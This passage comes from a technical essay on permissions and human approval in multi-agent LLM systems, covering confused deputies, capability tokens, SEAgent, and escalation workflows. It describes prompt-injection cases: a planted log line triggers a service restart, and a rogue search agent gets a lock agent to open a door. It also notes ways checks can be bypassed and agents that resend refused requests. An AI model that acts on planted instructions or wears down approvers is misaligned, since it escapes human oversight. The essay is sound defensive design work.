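Tymshare first let the compiler "switch hats", so it could open the output file with the user's authority and the statistics file with its own. This would have protected BILL, because the user's authority didn't cover it. But some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the fix didn't generalise well beyond files.

Hardy prefers *capabilities*. A capability both identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the output file. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler.

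The orchestrator would have to include a token authorising the restart in its request. It has no such token, so the subagent can't do the restart for it. If the engineer approves the restart, the orchestrator can include the resulting authorisation, and the subagent can use that.

This is harder with a language model than with the compiler, whose code could always choose the right capability. A model that can choose between the orchestrator's token and the payments team's token might choose the wrong one by mistake or by following a hidden instruction. The software around the model should therefore choose the token based on who made the request.

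The table compares the two answers. The middle column adds the option for a trusted agent to take responsibility.

| Request | Every caller needs the permission | A trusted agent can take responsibility | The requester supplies the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator asks for a payments restart that nobody approved | Blocked | Depends on that agent's rules | Blocked |
| The orchestrator asks for a restart that the engineer authorised | Blocked | Allowed if the rules accept the authorisation | Allowed |
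| A booking service asks a payment service to charge a traveller's card | Blocked | Allowed if the rules accept the traveller's consent | Allowed within the traveller's limit |
| The orchestrator restarts a staging service because of a planted log line | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

*Secure Internet Programming* (1997) compared capabilities, stack inspection and a third design for Java. It concluded that they were equally secure in theory, but that practical details favoured some aspects of each. The choice matters more for agents that provide services to others, because checking every caller for the permission blocks such a service unless somebody writes an exception.

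### Conditions for safe rerouting

The Tymshare incident and the two answers to it suggest four conditions for an agent that acts for a less privileged one:

1. It checks whether this requester may have this result.
2. It offers a narrow operation instead of general access.
3. It returns a result and not a credential.
4. It records where the request came from.

The compiler failed the first two. Nobody checked the user's right to overwrite BILL, and the user could name any file.

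The first check has to rely on something the requester doesn't control. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a pipeline of four agents with signed tokens tied to each task and a separate policy check. When an attacker had the secret used to sign tokens, the policy check contained the attack, but the signed tokens alone could not. A valid signature on the orchestrator's request is therefore not enough if someone could have produced it with a stolen secret.

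A narrow operation, such as "restart payments once, for an open incident", leaves the requester little to choose. "Run this command on the payments server" is broader because the requester chooses the command.

The agent can also keep its credentials out of the exchange. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of an operation. A *custodian*, which holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself. This protects the credentials, but the first condition still applies because the result itself may need protection. In the salary example, the user would get the salaries without ever getting a database password.

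The record of a request's origin has to show who wanted the action, as well as where the permission came from. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic proof that each hop's authority comes from a human grant. The subagent in case (d) could pass that test no matter who wanted the restart, because the payments team did give it the permission. Surapani and colleagues separate a graph of who delegated authority to whom from a graph of where information came from. They argue that a system should check both before each action, to find out what authority is available and whether the content behind the request should be allowed to trigger its use.

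The operations agent also has to pass along the fact that the request came from the orchestrator. If it calls another service under only its own name, that service will check the operations agent's rights instead of the orchestrator's, and the same problem will recur.

### Testing the conditions on a payment service

A payment service can have permission to charge cards for callers that lack it, like the processor in AAuth's flight booking example. A traveller might authorise up to $400 for a flight to Lisbon, and the booking service might then ask the payment service to charge $380.

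| Condition | What the payment service does | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Check the requester's right | Confirms that the traveller authorised this booking service to charge up to $400 for this flight | Anyone who learns the card's reference number can charge it, much as a Tymshare user only needed the name BILL |
| Offer a narrow operation | Charges the card once and pays the airline named in the booking | The booking service can send the money elsewhere |
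| Return a result | Returns a receipt number | The booking service keeps the card details and uses them again next month |
| Record the origin | Stores the traveller, their agent, the booking service and the authorisation | Nobody can settle a dispute about who ordered the flight |

With all four in place, the booking service gets a paid ticket but no general power to charge cards. This satisfies the traceable form of the no-amplification rule.

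The same conditions can make case (d) legitimate. Suppose the payments team publishes a rule that its restart agent will serve any on-call engineer who has an open payments incident. The agent verifies the engineer's request and the incident, restarts the service once, reports whether it worked and records who asked. The team has authorised this use in advance, so nobody has to wake up to approve it. If the team permits restarts only for its own incidents, the agent has to refuse, even if it records the request.

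### A framework that tracks messages between agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily one agent can misuse another's permissions. In its example, a user installs a web-search agent from an unverified source on AIOS-AutoGen, a system for running several agents together. The search agent has no access to the door lock, but it has hidden instructions to ask for the door to be opened before each search. It broadcasts "Help me unlock the front door", and the smart-lock agent obeys. A trustworthy search agent could do the same after reading a web page with a planted instruction.

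Their defence, SEAgent, uses *mandatory access control*, in which central rules decide what each program may do:

1. Before the agents start, someone labels the tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels include its sensitivity and whether its output is trustworthy. An agent is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", which means unverified.
2. While they work, SEAgent draws a graph of which users, agents and tools have passed information to which others.
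3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with its rules, starting with the most specific.
4. The first matching rule allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

The rule for confused deputies denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low", however many agents are in between. It blocks the door example because the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. A separate rule covers external data that leads to a sensitive action. Because the graph keeps information sources that have already finished their work, this approach covers much of what stack inspection misses.

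On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defence, 0.82% with an earlier system called IsolateGPT, and never with SEAgent. But those attacks used hidden instructions against single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies and reported only the door example as a case study.

Evidence on how SEAgent affects legitimate work is also limited. In single-agent tasks, it raised no false alarms when a task used one or two tools, and raised them in 5.13% of tasks with three or more. Both false alarms followed a search of Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled untrustworthy. They also ran travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five, but without labels or active rules. Those tests measured SEAgent's overhead and how its memory management affected task completion, but not how often its rules would block useful work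 between agents.

For the payments restart, much depends on the labels, because the confused-deputy rule depends on whether an agent is verified, not on which permissions it has. If the company labels both the orchestrator and the subagent "trusted", the rule allows case (d). The company would need its own rule and labels to distinguish the payments team's incidents from other people's.

The rule for external data causes a different problem, because logs often contain text that customers typed. If the company labels the log tool as external and untrustworthy, the rule blocks every restart that follows from reading the logs, including one the engineer wants. Labeling the tool trustworthy would let a planted instruction get past the rule. SEAgent can prompt the user instead of denying the action, but in case (c) the user has no authority over payments. The user can also allow the pattern permanently,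 and a later attack could use the same path.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even if every privileged agent meets the four conditions, several of them together can do something nobody authorised. Ji and colleagues mention an attack on Android phones that needs two apps, one that can read a user's Gmail credentials and another that can use the internet. The first passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out.

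One SEAgent rule denies any path from a tool that returns sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email, even if one agent reads the data and another sends the message. *Bounded Agents* similarly forbids certain pairs of actions within a session.

Such rules don't help when a limit applies to the agents' combined actions. Zhou and Zhang describe a task that permits the purchase of one item. The orchestrator gives two buying agents a limit of one item each, and both obey it, so the user gets two. The agents need a shared record of how many items they may still buy. The system has to check the record and reserve the item in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last one at the same moment.

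A purchase that times out may still have gone through. A conventional program can retry with the same identifier, which lets the shop recognise the duplicate. An agent might instead split the order or switch to another shop, so the identifier no longer matches. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the uncertain purchase and not treating the item as still available until someone finds out what happened.

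Other combinations depend on how the service works. OpenJDK notes that some Java permissions allowed a program to combine safe operations into an effect that would have required a stronger permission if requested directly. In the checkout example, the payments team might forbid restarts during a weekend sale but let a scaling agent change the number of payments servers. An orchestrator that asks for zero servers and then for ten has restarted the service. Each request is within the scaling agent's permission, so a check that considers each request separately would allow both.

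Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Somebody has to foresee dangerous combinations in order to list them. For the payments service, the team can avoid some of this need for foresight by adding a rule to the service itself that at least two servers must keep running throughout the sale. The service would then reject the request for zero servers regardless of which agent sent it.

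## How can escalation avoid stalling the work?

If no agent already holds the missing permission for this task, one of them has to ask a person for it, and the step waits for the answer. The total delay depends on how often this happens and how quickly people reply.

### How much waiting to expect

The numbers here are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and each has an independent 2% chance of needing a permission the agents lack. If the agents can only refuse, a task finishes only when none of its steps needs one:

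0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

So 55% of tasks fail, even though 98% of steps go through.

Every task can finish if requests are escalated to an approver who always agrees. A task makes 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 requests on average. If each answer takes 15 minutes and all work stops until it arrives, the average task waits 12 minutes. About 45% of tasks don't wait at all, 36% wait for one answer, and 19% wait for two or more. A company that runs 50 such tasks a day gets 40 requests, or one every 12 minutes of an eight-hour day.

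The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Finished by refusal alone | Requests per task | Waiting per task | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.8 | 12 min | 40 |
| 1% chance of a missing permission | 67% | 0.4 | 6 min | 20 |
| 5% chance of a missing permission | 13% | 2.0 | 30 min | 100 |
| Answers take 5 minutes | 45% | 0.8 | 4 min | 40 |
| One answer in ten takes 8 hours | 45% | 0.8 | 49 min | 40 |

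The chance of a missing permission matters most overall because it affects every column. A few slow answers can greatly increase the average wait. If one request in ten isn't answered until morning, the average quadruples, even though the other nine still take 15 minutes each.

In practice, permission needs are unlikely to be independent, because one missing permission can block several steps of the same task. More tasks would therefore finish without any request than if needs were independent, and one approval might unblock several steps at once.

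### Six ways to wait less

A team can reduce idle time by asking for permission less often, doing other useful work while waiting, or limiting the length of the wait. The table shows whether each of six methods satisfies each form of the no-amplification rule.

| Method | Strict form | Traceable form | What it gives up in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict needs and ask at the start | Met if the caller gets the permission and passes on part of it | Met if the person holds the permission and grants it for this task | The grant rests on a guess, so some of it may go unused |
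| Combine requests from several subagents | Met if each subagent's share fits within the caller's grant | Met if the approver decides on each item | Each item gets less attention |
| Continue independent steps | Met, because no grant changes | Met | The situation may no longer match the request |
| Save state and wait for days | Met during the wait | Met during the wait | The agent resumes with old information |
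| Treat silence as refusal | Met | Met | A missed message has the same effect as a considered "no" |
| Approve limits in advance | Met if the caller's grant includes those limits | Met if someone who holds the permission set the limits for this task | Nobody looks at the individual request |

### Asking before the work starts

In AAuth, a person can approve a mission before the agent begins. Hardt gives the example of planning a holiday in Japan for two adults, with a budget of around $5,000 and an instruction to propose an itinerary before booking. The agent asks for tools to search the web, book flights and book hotels, and the person can question or change the proposal. In the sample approval, the agent may search and read web pages without interruption but must ask before it uses either booking tool.

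The person server then checks later requests against the mission, so it can answer many of them without waiting for anyone's input.

The mission's list of sites records what the person approved at the start, but the agent can get access to other sites later if the person server's policy allows it. The protocol does not enforce the mission's list of tools, because an agent uses tools locally, where no other party can observe it. Hardt describes the token for a remote service as the only hard control in AAuth.

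Suppose the on-call engineer approved the mission "find out why checkout is slow and fix it". The person server could decide that restarting payments fits this mission and approve the restart without waking the engineer. Whether that approval satisfies the traceable form depends on how the server interprets the mission's wording.

If the work changes along the way, the agent can send an *update*, such as a note that the chosen hotel is full and that it will propose a similar one nearby. The original text stays fixed, the existing tokens stay valid, and the agent keeps working. But an update may also broaden the work, and the person server may accept it without asking anyone. This is convenient for a change of hotel but risky for a production restart, so the server should ask the person whenever an update adds a new kind of effect.

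*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) instead proposes a structured mission, which would tie an agent's separate access tokens to one task that a person approved. Software can compare structured terms more consistently than prose. Between companies, though, structured terms face Hardt's objection that everyone would first have to agree on what the terms mean.

Asking early can increase the total number of approval requests. If predicting which permissions a task needs halves the chance that one is missing, requests during the work fall from 40 a day to 20. But if all 50 tasks begin with an approval screen, the total rises to 70. This can still be worthwhile, because the engineer is at the keyboard when handing over a task and can answer right away.

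### One request for several subagents

An orchestrator can also ask once for a whole group, as the OAuth draft for groups of agents allows. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration*, describe two ways to do this:

- If the orchestrator knows all the subtasks in advance, it gets one token that lists what each subagent may do at which service. It can split this into separate tokens, so that each subagent sees only its own part.
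- If it chooses subagents as it goes, it gets a token for a task and later signs a credential for each subagent that it selects. A subagent that joins halfway needs no new token from the authorisation server.

An optional mode adds the group and member limits described earlier, and also caps what the members can use in total. In the draft's example, the group may read and update two resources with at most 100 calls, and one member may only read one of them with at most 20 calls. Write R for the group's resources, O for its operations and N for its maximum number of calls, and Rᵢ, Oᵢ and nᵢ for those of member i. The authorisation server ensures that

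Rᵢ ⊆ R, Oᵢ ⊆ O and n₁ + n₂ + … ≤ N

The limit on the sum matters because a separate subset check on each member would let ten subagents make 100 calls each. The limit also solves the problem of the two buying agents from the previous section, since a permission to buy one item can't become a permission to buy two.

Giving each subagent a fixed share of calls can stall work unnecessarily. Suppose five subagents get 20 calls each, and one needs 25. It has to stop until the orchestrator gets it a new token, even if the other four have hardly used their calls. The limits also list resources and operations separately, so a subagent could be allowed a combination of the two that nobody intended, as in the *Bounded Agents* model.

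One answer from the person is enough only if the orchestrator correctly predicted what the group would need. If a subagent's request exceeds the group's authority, the server can return the error "scope_exceeds_group", and someone has to ask the person again.

Approval software can also combine requests that arise during the work. If four subagents ask within a few minutes of each other, it can show all four requests on one screen. In the example with 40 requests a day, groups of four would reduce the interruptions to ten, though the engineer would still make 40 decisions. The engineer should decide on each request separately, except for exact duplicates. With a single "Approve all" button, the engineer could inadvertently approve a production restart along with a request to read one more log. Urgent requests shouldn't have to wait for a group to fill up.

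### Working while a request is open

The agents may have other work to do while they wait. If an answer takes T minutes and they have W minutes of work that doesn't depend on it, they lose

max(0, T − W)

minutes. With a 15-minute answer and 10 minutes of other work, each request costs five minutes instead of 15, and the average wait per task falls from 12 minutes to four.

An agent loses less time if it asks for a permission as soon as it sees the need, before it reaches the blocked step. The diagnostic subagent could ask about the restart while it is still checking the last logs. An early request has less evidence behind it, so the agent has to add what it finds later, or withdraw the request if the new evidence doesn't support it.

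Some steps that can be done without a permission are still useless if it is refused. In Bhatia and Neuman's flat rental, the assistant didn't need the documents to pay the deposit, but the payment was only useful if the user agreed to send them. Agents should therefore put off such steps when they are irreversible.

The agents also have to keep the pending request accurate. If another subagent changes the payments configuration while the engineer is reviewing the restart request, the engineer will be deciding based on outdated information.

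### Waits that last for days

An agent that stays active while it waits uses computing resources and can lose its work in a crash. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to the internet infrastructure company's platform for building agents, describes a way around this. A function called waitForApproval() stops a workflow and saves its state, so the wait can last for months without an agent running. In the sample code, an expense claim goes through these steps:

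1. The workflow checks the claim and reports that it is waiting for approval.
2. It pauses for up to seven days.
3. After four hours, a scheduled job sends a reminder if the workflow is still waiting.
4. After 24 hours, another job escalates the request to a manager.
5. If someone approves, the workflow continues and processes the claim.

Cloudflare has a second mechanism for agents that write and run their own code. When that code calls a tool that needs approval, the platform records the call with its arguments and stops before the tool runs. After approval, it reruns the code from the beginning, taking the results of earlier calls from a log instead of repeating them, and then makes the approved call. So an agent that created a ticket before the pause won't create another one.

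However, the replayed results can be out of date by the time approval arrives. If the program read the payments logs on Monday and gets approval on Thursday, the replay gives it Monday's logs. The program needs to check the service again immediately before the restart.

A saved wait also doesn't ensure that the right person answers. In Cloudflare's sample page, the "Approve" button sends the name "admin" with the decision. The sample for several approvers counts approvals from different users until there are enough. For case (c), a real system would have to take each identity from a verified login and require one approval from the engineer and one from the payments team.

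In AAuth, a mission is either active or terminated, and nobody can suspend it. Hardt explains that the person server can't notify an agent that work can resume, so the agent would have to keep checking indefinitely. For a pause of hours or more, he recommends ending the mission and starting a new one that fits the new circumstances. Requests further down a chain expire even sooner. If the token from a traveller's agent expires while a booking service is waiting for consent, the pending request expires too, and the booking service has to start over with a newer token.

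Cloudflare's approach saves the work, while AAuth's makes someone look at the task again. A long wait is reasonable for an expense claim, which changes little in a week, but even an hour may be too long for a payments restart. Either way, the system should save the request, not a credential, because a token issued after the approval can expire within minutes, whereas one that works from Monday to Thursday leaves standing authority in place for three days.

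### When nobody answers

A deadline limits how long slow answers can delay work. In the case where one answer in ten takes eight hours and the average task waits 49 minutes, letting requests expire after 30 minutes cuts the average wait to about 13 minutes. But about 8% of tasks, or four of the 50 each day, then end without the permission they requested.

A second approver, who must also hold the permission, can keep most of these tasks from stalling. If the second approver takes over after 30 minutes and answers in 15, the average wait is about 14 minutes and every task can still finish.

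Silence must count as refusal. If the system treated it as consent, the subagent would be using a permission that could not be traced to anyone who granted it.

The agent should still be able to tell a decision from a lack of response. AAuth has separate error codes for a request that someone denied, one that the user opened but didn't finish, and one that timed out. An agent may start a new request after a timeout, but a denial answers the request.

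### Limits that someone approved in advance

A request that the organisation has already settled needs no waiting at all. *When AI Subagents Call MCP Tools, Who Owns the Permission Decision?* describes a *token broker*, a service that issues short-lived credentials to subagents:

1. The subagent proposes a call to a tool.
2. A policy check compares the call with the limits and with any consent that the user has given.
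3. If the call passes, the broker issues a token that is tied to this subagent and covers only this action.
4. The subagent makes the call.
5. The system records both the decision and what actually happened.

Permit.io suggests limiting the permissions of each kind of subagent, whatever its parent may do. For example, a subagent that summarises support tickets could read ticket details but never issue a refund. Permit.io's post also describes a subagent without such a limit. It is meant to draft a reply to a customer, but it can also issue refunds because its configuration lets it connect to the payments server. The limits therefore have to name actions and not just servers.

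If such limits cover three quarters of the requests in the earlier illustration, the engineer gets ten a day instead of 40, and the average task waits three minutes. The remaining ten are the unusual ones, which most need a person's judgement.

These limits have to be as specific as the ones for a reviewing model. If a limit is as vague as "any restart that helps", short-lived tokens shorten each use but don't narrow the authority. The broker also has to count uses across the whole chain, or an orchestrator could get ten restarts by starting ten subagents.

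### When agents wait for each other

Suppose the orchestrator gives the diagnostic subagent 10 minutes, but the subagent's request to the engineer stays open for 30 minutes. When the 10 minutes run out, the orchestrator stops waiting and starts a replacement. The engineer approves the restart at minute 20. The original subagent then restarts payments, and the replacement may also ask for a restart.

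A caller's deadline must be later than that of anything it is waiting for. It should allow for the engineer's deadline, the time the subagent needs to act, and a margin for reporting back. If the caller stops early, it must first cancel the open request. In AAuth, the person server then tells the user that the agent has withdrawn the request, so nobody approves a request that is no longer needed.

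Token expiry can cause a similar problem, because in AAuth a token expires no later than the one used to obtain it. In Hardt's example, an agent that presents a token with thirty seconds left gets a new one that also lasts thirty seconds. The engineer's approval could then expire before the subagent can use it. Agents should renew any token with less than five minutes left, starting at the top of the chain.

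Two agents can also block each other. The subagent waits for permission, while the orchestrator waits for the subagent's finished report and ignores everything else until it arrives, so the request never reaches the engineer. A caller must therefore keep handling requests from its subagents while it waits for their results.

Limits approved in advance can cause the same kind of *deadlock*. For example, the payments team might allow one restart tonight. The diagnostic subagent reserves it, then waits for a deployment agent to install a corrected configuration. But the deployment agent won't install it until it has reserved the restart that the change requires, so neither can proceed. An agent should reserve a limited permission only when it is ready to use it, and release it if it has to wait. The system can also record which agents are waiting for each other and reject any wait that would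 complete a cycle. Deadlines handle the cases that both rules miss.

### When the answer comes too late

An approval can arrive after the fault has cleared, the engineer has changed the goal, or the orchestrator has ended, leaving the subagent with a valid permission for work that nobody wants any more.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, offer a useful distinction for this. They write Dᵢ for the most that agent i may do under its delegation, and Eᵢ(t) for what it may do at time t, and require that

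Eᵢ(t) ⊆ Dᵢ

An approval can add the restart to Dᵢ, but the subagent can use it only while it is also in Eᵢ(t). In their model, software recalculates Eᵢ(t) when an agent elsewhere in the chain has a security problem. A compromised orchestrator can therefore make its subagent lose the permission, even though the subagent's own credentials are still valid. A problem further down the chain can also restrict the agents above it, but only for the affected branch of work, so the other branches can continue.

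Khan and Syed's model is about compromised agents, and they support it with worked examples rather than tests on running systems. The same check would also suit cases where the orchestrator has ended or the task has changed. Just before the restart, the enforcement point should confirm that the task is still open, the caller is still active, and the condition in the request still holds. If any of these is no longer true, the approval lapses.

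This check can itself stall work. By default, the model denies a request if information about the chain is missing or out of date, so a fault in the system that supplies this information would stop every action that requires the check. A team could reserve the check for actions that are hard to undo and let agents keep reading logs without it.

AAuth covers part of this. After the person server ends a mission, it rejects further requests under that mission. If the work no longer fits the old description, the agent needs a new mission, which replaces the old one. But tokens that the agents already have may keep working. When someone withdraws the parent's grant, its subagents can't get new tokens, but their existing ones work until they expire, which takes at most an hour. An unwanted restart could happen within that hour, so a check at the moment of use is still necessary.

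### When the same request keeps coming back

Approvers tend to grow less careful as requests pile up, so an agent that keeps asking can get approval it shouldn't. If the engineer refuses four of the day's 40 requests and the agents resend each of those four three times, the engineer gets 12 extra prompts for actions they have already refused.

The software that delivers requests should allow only one open request per action and task, regardless of which subagent sends it. After a refusal, it should accept another request for that action only if the facts have changed, and the new request should show what changed. A timeout justifies one more attempt, preferably to a different approver. AAuth recommends a related limit of five rounds of questions before a decision.

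If the engineer keeps approving the same action, such as daily log access for the diagnostic subagent, someone should review whether to include it in the subagent's normal grant or allow it within a limit set in advance. That review should happen during working hours, not in the middle of an incident. Cloudflare likewise advises developers to ask for confirmation only for actions with meaningful consequences, such as making a payment, sending an email or changing data.
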